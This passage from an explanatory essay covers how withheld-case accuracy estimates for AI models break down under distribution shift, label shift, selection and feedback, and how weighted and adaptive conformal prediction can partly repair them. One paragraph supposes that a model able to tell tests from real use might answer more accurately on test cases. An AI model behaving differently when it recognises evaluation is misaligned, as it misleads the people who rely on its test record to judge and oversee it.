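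One question was whether the EU would amend its nuclear sanctions on Iran between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The EU had amended them in February, April, July and September, and the agent gave a 95% chance of another amendment, but the next one didn't come until March 2026. The September package had been a complete overhaul, timed to a deadline in mid-October, so there was little left to amend. The agent had found the overhaul and its deadline in its research and noted that the package might reduce the need for further action, but it decided that a pause would contradict the established pattern.

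The other two forecasts failed in a similar way. The Argentine peso had fallen 6.5% in five days, and an agent gave an 85% chance that it would be down at least 8% by the end of the year. An election six days later went as expected, the peso rose about 10% the next day, and it ended the period down about 5%. An agent gave a 25% chance that New York's 2025 mayoral election would reach 1.3 million ballots, because none had since 2001. But this race was unusually competitive, and 2.2 million people voted.

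Schwarz found these examples by looking through failed forecasts, so they don't show how common the mistake is. Even a calibrated forecaster is wrong on one in 20 of its 95% forecasts. He says he has seen agents make this mistake more often than the opposite one, but gives no count. Newer models have since been tested on the successor benchmark, BTF-3, where FutureSearch reports a Brier-scale score of 0.120 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.132 for Opus 4.8. We can't tell from an overall score whether a model still trusts old patterns too much.

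A withheld-case test would not have caught the sanctions mistake, because the pattern failed only after the last case on record. If someone had withheld the July or September amendment, the pattern would have predicted it correctly.

### The new case is of another kind

Average accuracy, like average coverage, can hide a large difference between kinds of case. Suppose the charity runs leave-one-out on all 40 applications and then separates those for local projects from those for overseas ones:

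| Applications | Cases | Right | Accuracy | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local projects | 30 | 27 | 90% | 0.74–0.97 |
| Overseas projects | 10 | 3 | 30% | 0.11–0.60 |
| All | 40 | 30 | 75% | 0.60–0.86 |

If the charity relies on the 75%, it will trust the model too little on an application for a local project and far too much on one for an overseas project. The average also depends on the mix of applications. If half of next year's applications are for overseas projects, overall accuracy will fall to 60%, even though the model is no worse at predicting either kind.

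Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, measured this effect across exam subjects. They gave LLaMA-13B, an early open-weight model, four-option questions from 16 subjects in the MMLU benchmark. They used half of one subject's questions to set a threshold for prediction sets that should contain the right answer 90% of the time, then checked how often the sets contained it on other questions. They repeated this over 100 random splits.

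Coverage was close to 90% when the threshold was set and tested on questions from the same subject, but only about 83% when it was set on high school computer science and tested on business ethics. The gaps were smaller between related subjects with similar accuracy, such as anatomy, clinical knowledge and high school biology.

A loss of seven points is more serious than it may sound because these prediction sets were very large. When the team calibrated and tested on the same subject, the average set contained 3.2 of the four options for high school computer science and 3.4 for business ethics. Picking three options at random would cover the right answer 75% of the time. The model is also several generations old, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current models.

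### The record is a selection

The charity can score the model only on cases whose outcomes it knows, and those may not be typical. Suppose it sent 60 applications, and the funder approved 20 and refused 40. Staff kept the files for all 20 approved applications but threw away half of the refused ones, leaving 40 files. The model is right on 90% of the approved applications and 60% of the refused ones.

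- On the files: (18 + 12) / 40 = 75%
- On everything the charity sent: (18 + 24) / 60 = 70%

Shuffling the 40 files doesn't help, because the missing refusals aren't among them. If the charity remembers how many it threw away, it can count each remaining refusal twice, which gives the correct 70%. This assumes the lost refusals were like the ones it kept. Statisticians call this kind of difference label shift, which means that the outcomes occur at different rates, but paid applications still look like other paid ones, and refused applications like other refused ones.

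Selection can also depend on the kind of case. On election night, forecasters have to predict the results in the remaining counties from those that report first. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) simulated this in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* with data from the 2020 US presidential election. They fitted a regression to the 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone, then used demographics to predict the change in the Democratic vote in the other 1,957. Prediction intervals meant to cover 90% of those counties covered only 74.3%.

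The charity's own judgment also affects which cases enter the record. If staff never send ideas they think are weak, the record contains no outcomes for those ideas. The 75% then applies to applications staff would have sent anyway, so the charity can't rely on it when asking the model about an idea they would normally drop.

### The prediction changes the outcome

In the test, the model's predictions can't affect the withheld outcomes, because the funder has already decided them. But the charity may act on a prediction about a new application and change the outcome. Suppose the model predicts "refused" for ten new applications, and the funder would have refused eight of them. Staff rewrite all ten, and four of those eight now succeed. The model's accuracy on these predictions falls from 80% to 40%, although its warnings were useful.

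If staff drop the ten applications instead, the charity will never learn their outcomes. Its later records will also be selected in a new way, because they will contain only applications that the model predicted would succeed. The charity could avoid both problems by choosing a few applications at random and sending them unchanged, whatever the model predicts. The model's accuracy on those would show how good its predictions are when nobody acts on them, though the charity might lose some grants by doing this.

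If a model can distinguish tests from real use, its record could also be unrepresentative. For example, it might answer more accurately on cases it identifies as tests. Wording the new case exactly like the withheld ones removes some of the clues, but an old date could still reveal that a case is a test.

### Weighting past cases by resemblance

If the mix of cases has changed, the charity can give more weight to the past cases that resemble the new ones. The weight for a case with description $x$ is

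$$w(x)=\frac{\text{how common } x \text{ is among the new cases}}{\text{how common } x \text{ is among the past cases}}$$

In the earlier table, a quarter of the past applications were for overseas projects. If half of the new ones will be, each overseas case gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.25 = 2, and each local case gets 0.5 / 0.75 = 2/3. The weighted accuracy is

$$\frac{27\times\tfrac23+3\times2}{30\times\tfrac23+10\times2}=\frac{24}{40}=60\%$$

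which is the right answer for the new mix.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, applied the same weights to split conformal prediction, so that each past error counts in proportion to its weight instead of equally. They proved that this restores the 90% guarantee under covariate shift, in which the descriptions change but the chance of each outcome for a given description does not. In the charity's case, the funder could receive more overseas applications, as long as it judged each one as it did before.

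They tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aerofoils. The model was a linear regression with five input variables, and they resampled the test cases to make some conditions more common than in the calibration data. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 82.2% of these cases, while intervals with the correct weights covered 90.8%.

A user normally has to estimate the weights. Tibshirani and colleagues trained a classifier to tell new cases from past ones using only their descriptions. If the classifier gives a case a probability $p$ of being new, the weight is proportional to $p/(1-p)$. Coverage with the estimated weights was 91.0%. But the method needs many new cases, and the charity has only one. The charity would have to guess the future mix or use the rate for the kind of application it is sending. A full text description is also much harder to weight than five numbers.

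Weighting also makes the estimate less precise, because a few cases can dominate it. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

$$\hat n=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Weighting the charity's 40 cases reduces their effective sample size to about 30. In the aerofoil test, coverage varied more between trials when the cases were weighted, and the smaller effective sample fully explained the difference.

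A large weight on a very rare kind of case does less damage than some theory suggests. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example with weights of about 21 for one group and 0.99 for everything else. Bounds based on the largest weight effectively divide the size of the calibration set by 21. The paper proves bounds that depend instead on how much the weights vary overall and on the average weight among the most heavily weighted new cases.

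### How much coverage can a change cost?

Weighting by resemblance doesn't help if the funder now judges the same application differently. Barber and colleagues found a limit on the damage that applies to any kind of change. Let $Z$ be all the past cases and the new one, in order, and let $Z^i$ be the same list with past case $i$ and the new case swapped. The user chooses a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 for each past case. Then

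$$\text{loss of coverage}\;\le\;\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,d_{\mathrm{TV}}(Z,Z^i)}{1+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i}$$

The total variation distance, $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Here it is 0 if swapping the two cases leaves the distribution unchanged, and 1 if the data always reveal whether the cases were swapped. The loss of coverage is at most the weighted average of this distance over all the swaps, so it is zero if the cases are exchangeable.

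Suppose the charity has its 20 withheld waiting times in date order, and the funder appointed a new director after the tenth. Assume the cases are independent and the last ten are like the new case. At worst, the first ten have nothing in common with the new case, so their distance from it is 1.

| Weights | Largest possible loss | Guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 48 points | 42% |
| Each case gets 8% less than the one after it | 27 points | 63% |
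| 0 before the new director, 1 afterwards | None | 90% |

If the charity knows when the change happened, it should drop the older cases. If it doesn't know, giving older cases gradually smaller weights offers some protection. The charity can't make the weights fall much faster, because a bounded 90% interval requires them to add up to at least nine, and they currently add up to 9.3. It also has to choose the weights without looking at the errors.

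These are worst cases, and the real loss may be much smaller. A stronger version of the bound uses only the model's errors, so a change in the funder that doesn't affect those errors causes no loss. Coverage can even rise if a change makes the funder more predictable.

Barber and colleagues tested giving older measurements less weight, using 3,444 measurements of electricity transfers between two Australian states over two and a half years in the 1990s. Ordinary conformal prediction with a 90% target covered 85.2%. Giving each measurement 1% less weight than the one after it raised coverage to 89.0%, with slightly wider intervals. When they shuffled the measurements to remove any change over time, ordinary conformal prediction covered 89.9%, so the earlier shortfall had come from the order of the measurements. In the election test, weighting counties by how similar their demographics had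 been in 2016 raised coverage from 74.3% to 82.0%. Fitting the regression with the same weights raised it to 84.0%, still short of the target.

The same work could also help with language models, which don't meet full conformal prediction's requirement that the predictor ignore the order of its examples. Barber and colleagues removed this requirement by swapping the positions of the new case and a randomly chosen past case before making the prediction. Huang and colleagues, who tested full conformal prediction on a small transformer, suggest using this approach to extend their method to ordinary language models.

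### Adjusting as outcomes arrive

If the charity makes many predictions and learns their outcomes, it can correct its intervals as it goes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, widen the next interval after a miss and narrow it slightly after a success. They do this by changing the error rate $\alpha_t$ used to make each interval:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t)$$

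Here $\alpha$ is the target error rate, $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the step size. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.005, a miss lowers the rate from 10% to 9.55%, and a success raises it to 10.05%.

This method needs no assumption about how the world changes. After $T$ predictions, the share of misses differs from the target by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}$$

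With the settings above, the bound is 181 divided by $T$. After 40 predictions it is 4.5, which is useless because a share can't be off by more than 1. The charity would need about 3,600 outcomes to guarantee that its share of misses is within five percentage points of the target. A step size of 0.1 would lower the bound to 0.25 after 40 predictions, but a single miss would cut the error rate from 10% to 1%, and a bounded 99% interval requires 99 withheld cases.

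The method is better suited to daily data. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the volatility of 12 stocks, basing each prediction on about five years of trading days. It performed well on all 12. A version with a fixed error rate clearly failed on at least four, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

The guarantee also covers only the long-run average error rate, so the intervals could be too narrow for months and too wide afterwards. Gibbs and Candès also analysed how closely the method tracks the ideal error rate at each moment, but that result needed stronger assumptions, including a known amount of change. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) describes a later method that doesn't need those assumptions and adapts when the speed of change varies.

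### Withholding the newest cases

A random split can hide change over time, because the shown and withheld cases come from the same years. The charity could instead show its 20 oldest applications and withhold the 20 newest. If the funder's priorities have been changing gradually, the score will reflect the accuracy lost by predicting from out-of-date examples.

This can be too pessimistic, since the charity will have newer examples to show when it predicts the next application. The charity can reduce the problem by using the prequential approach, which predicts each of the 20 newest applications from all the earlier ones. This still takes 20 calls.

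*FutureSim* (2026) tests forecasting agents in a similar way. It replays world events in date order and gives the agents only articles published up to the current simulated date. The questions concern events after the models' knowledge cutoffs.

Withholding the newest cases assumes that the next change will be like the recent ones. It gives a reasonable estimate if the funder changes a little each year, but it can't account for a new director who starts tomorrow. The sanctions forecast would also have passed this test, because the September amendment fitted the pattern. With only 20 withheld cases, the charity also can't learn much from comparing the two kinds of split.

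### Scoring groups separately

The simplest way to handle the difference between local and overseas projects is to report accuracy separately, 90% for local projects and 30% for overseas ones. This assumes only that cases are exchangeable within each group, so it still works if the mix changes. But each estimate is less precise because it uses fewer cases. With only ten overseas cases, the charity can't be sure that the model does worse than a coin flip on overseas projects.

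The charity should choose the groups before it looks at the results. If it picks ten of the 40 cases at random, there is about a 5% chance that the model got five or fewer of them right. If it tries 20 unrelated ways of choosing ten cases, there is a 64% chance that at least one group scores this low. A score of three out of ten is much stronger evidence, because a group chosen in advance would score that low by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

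### When nothing in the record is similar

Suppose the charity has only ever applied to one private foundation, and its next application is to a government department in another country. None of these repairs can tell it how accurate the model will be:

- Weighting by resemblance has no similar cases to count. If the charity gives every past case a weight of zero, the conformal interval includes every possible waiting time.
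- Online adjustment needs outcomes from the new department, and there are none yet.
- The newest past applications are as different from this one as the oldest.
- Scoring groups separately leaves the new application in a group of its own, with no past cases to score.

Barber and colleagues point out that no method can guarantee coverage in this situation without further assumptions. The charity could assume that the department judges applications much as the foundation does, and use the 75%. But the 40 past applications contain no evidence for this, and testing more of them wouldn't provide any.
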